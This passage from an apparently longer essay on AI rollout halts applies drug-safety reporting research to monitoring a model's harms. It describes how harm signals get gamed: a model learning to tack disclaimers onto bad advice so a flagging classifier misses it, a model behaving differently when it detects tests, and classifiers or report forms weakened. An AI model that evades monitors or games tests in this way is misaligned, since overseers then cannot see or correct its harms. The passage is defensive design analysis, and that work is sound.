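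Reports can also rise because people have heard about a harm, which drug-safety researchers call stimulated reporting. Nobody needs to be dishonest. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered some patients' complaints in early 2018, and television followed in September. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, compared monthly reports of side effects before and after the coverage:

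| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| Five months before any coverage | 6 |
| Newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| Television coverage | 79.25 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the items didn't mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. The researchers attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to, or blame a new medicine for ordinary symptoms. Some patients may instead have had a real problem for months and only then learned where to report it, and the study can't distinguish them from patients affected by nocebo.

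News coverage and reports of vaccine adverse events also tend to rise together. *The role of media and the Internet on vaccine adverse event reporting* (2014) compared Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), with a meningitis vaccine over the two and a half years after each was approved in the US. Gardasil had more press coverage, more internet searches and more VAERS reports. *Bad news* (Faasse, Porsius and colleagues, 2017) studied Gardasil in New Zealand over seven and a half years. After adjusting for the number of doses given, more news articles in one month predicted more adverse event reports in the next.

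*Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* describes a rise in reports of suspected side effects from 2013, followed by more press attention and, in March 2015, a television documentary that prompted further accounts. Vaccination fell from a peak of over 90%. In Japan, the government suspended its active recommendation of the HPV vaccine in 2013 amid continuous media reports of severe side effects, according to *Newspaper coverage before and after the HPV vaccination crisis began in Japan*. It didn't fully restore the recommendation until 2022. Neither study proves that news coverage caused the side-effect reports, which in Denmark began rising before press attention increased.

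Publicity can increase even hospital visits, which are usually stronger evidence than complaints. Asan, Kleine-Borgmann and colleagues (2024), in *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis*, found that visits for headache to one German neurological emergency room rose by 171.7% after news of the rare clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine. A developer that counted "went to hospital after using the assistant" would face the same problem. It could count admissions instead, because a doctor has to agree to those.

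Official attention may increase reporting less when it comes without alarming stories. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) examined 11 medicines that European regulators had listed for extra monitoring and found a gradual rise in reports but no sudden jump. Warnings can also get real cases reported sooner. After the FDA issued an advisory about the antibiotic telithromycin, the median delay between a reaction and its report fell from 327.5 days to 16, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*.

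A developer can distinguish some of these effects by recording when each event happened as well as when someone reported it. If a news story brings in 50 reports and 40 describe events from before the story, those 40 are a backlog. The developer still needs to investigate them, but they don't show that the model got worse the week of the story.

### Improving the number without reducing the harm

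In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any number used to decide whether to halt a product.

Staff can tune the product in ways that lower a harm signal without reducing the harm. If a developer trains an assistant on conversations that its software flagged for dangerous medical advice, the model may learn to give better advice, or it may learn to add "check with your doctor" to the same bad advice, which the software flags less often. Volkswagen went much further with its diesel cars. Its software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A model that recognises tests can also distort findings by behaving differently during them,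 even if nobody designed it to.

Staff can also lower the count by making the classifier less sensitive. The specimen rule expects 90 confirmed misuse cases a week on the new version and requires a rollback at 180. If the classifier caught 45% of misuse instead of 90%, the expected count would fall to 45. Misuse could then double and the count would reach only 90, half the rollback threshold. Staff might have a good reason for the change, such as reducing false flags. The developer can protect the rule by setting the threshold as a multiple of the old version's count under the same classifier. If the multiple is two, a count of 90 against 45 would still trigger a rollback.

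The reporting form is even easier to change. Moving the complaint button into a submenu or removing "dangerous medical advice" from the list of categories would cut the number of reports overnight.

The exposure can change too. If the new version sent users a daily greeting and each greeting counted as a conversation, the developer might record 20 million conversations in a week instead of 10 million. Twenty serious events would then be 1 per million, the same rate as the old version's.

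Random samples of unflagged conversations would reveal much of this. If flags have halved but the samples contain as much bad advice as before, the drop in flags does not reflect an improvement in the model.

### Checking reports before counting them

Verifying every report to guard against false ones can take a huge amount of work. The FDA's adverse event database held 32.8 million reports by March 2026, 48% of them from consumers, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take one person about 2,700 years of full-time work.

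Dai and colleagues list checking a subset of complaints as one option. If a developer checked a random 100 of 1,000 complaints and found 60 genuine, it could estimate that about 600 were genuine overall, with a plausible range of 500 to 700. It should still check every report of a death or serious injury.

Stricter checks can remove signals of real harm along with false ones. Qi and colleagues kept a drug's signal only if it held up among reports from health professionals. That rule excluded the inflated tenofovir signal, but it also removed one for glutamine, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, because consumers had filed all 22 reports. Nobody knows whether the glutamine signal was real. A less strict check, removing only the reports labelled as coming from lawyers, eliminated just one of 47 signals, because many people recruited by lawyers report as consumers.

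Suppose the assistant's reviewers confirm a serious event only if the user supplies a hospital record. The table shows what happens when some genuine cases have no record, even when the developer lowers the freeze threshold to compensate.

| Share of real events that reviewers confirm | Events expected at the old rate | Freeze at | Chance of freezing a harmless version | Chance of freezing a version that doubles the rate |
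|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 15 | 8% | 90% |
| Half | 5 | 9 | 7% | 67% |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |

If reviewers confirmed half the events and the developer left the threshold at 15, the chance of freezing the harmful version would fall from 90% to 8%. Verification would then suppress the harm signal even though reviewers had handled every report honestly. To prevent this, the developer could count any report that reviewers haven't resolved within 72 hours. Someone could exploit this rule by submitting many false reports, so unresolved reports should be able to freeze a rollout but not roll it back.

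Deduplication has a similar drawback. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found 61,780 cases in the FDA's database, almost 1%, that matched another on drugs, reactions, dates, age and sex. Other duplicates are harder to find because the same case can arrive through several channels under different numbers. Qi and colleagues looked for these by comparing treatment dates, event dates, sex and country, and acknowledged that two different patients could match on all four. For the assistant, a hundred nearly identical complaints might come from one campaign or from a hundred accounting firms that lost files to the same fault. The developer should group the complaints and investigate, because deleting 99 of them would hide real harm if they came from separate firms.

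Blinded adjudication takes reviewers' time and adds delay. Reviewers deciding whether an event happened should also not know whether a lawyer, journalist or competitor reported it, because knowing the source could lead them to dismiss a true report. An analyst can check the sources afterwards for signs of stimulated reporting.

### Evidence that is harder to game

Control outcomes, which the new model can't affect, can reveal when publicity or a campaign is inflating complaints. If complaints about billing rise as fast as complaints about medical advice, users are probably complaining more in general. The method needs many controls, so Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100, and clinical experts reviewed their list for the swine flu vaccine. Even a good set won't catch a campaign about one harm, because complaints about the controls won't rise.

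Several signals are better than one only if they can be wrong independently. Press stories, internet searches and user complaints drive one another, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Agreement between complaints and a simulated test adds more, because a crowd can't easily influence the test. But requiring two signals to agree misses more harms. If each detects 80% of harms independently, only 64% will be detected by both. A developer could freeze a rollout on one signal and require a second before a rollback, except for events on its unconditional list.

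Developers have a harder time tuning a model to a measure that changes without notice. An outside tester could keep a private set of test questions and replace a third of them each month. Scores from different months would then be harder to compare, so the tester would have to run each new set on both the old and new versions of the model. The thresholds should stay fixed and public so that developers can plan for them and a regulator can't halt any model it likes by secretly changing them.

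### Contesting a halt in good faith

A developer that disputes a halt may be protecting its revenue, but it may also be right. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had shown a way around the safeguards but disagreed about whether this justified withdrawing the model, and each could have been sincere.

Suppose the government and Anthropic both thought there was a 5% chance that the bypass would lead to serious harm. If the government believed a late halt would do 100 times as much damage as an unnecessary one, it should have halted once the chance reached about 1%. If Anthropic put the ratio at 10, it should have waited until the chance reached 9%. More evidence about the bypass might not have settled the argument unless they also agreed on how much damage each mistake would do.

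Evidence would have settled other parts of the dispute. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had comparable abilities, and both claims were testable. A reviewer with security clearance could have tried the method on a range of requests, recorded how often it worked, and repeated them on competitors' models. The halt could have stayed in force during those tests, so the review would not have left the public exposed. Perez separates the question of whose knowledge counts from the question of what evidence justifies a stop, and the Fable 5 order left both to the government.

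Publishing the reasons for a halt would let outsiders judge whether it was honest, and would discourage officials or companies from ordering one for other reasons. But a full description of the bypass would have helped attackers, and news of any halt will bring in more reports about the model. On the day of the halt, the authority could publish the type of finding, the rule it met and the result of the independent test, then release the technical details once the developer has fixed the fault. It should also mark the date of the announcement in its data, so that nobody later mistakes the resulting rise in complaints for proof that the halt was justified.
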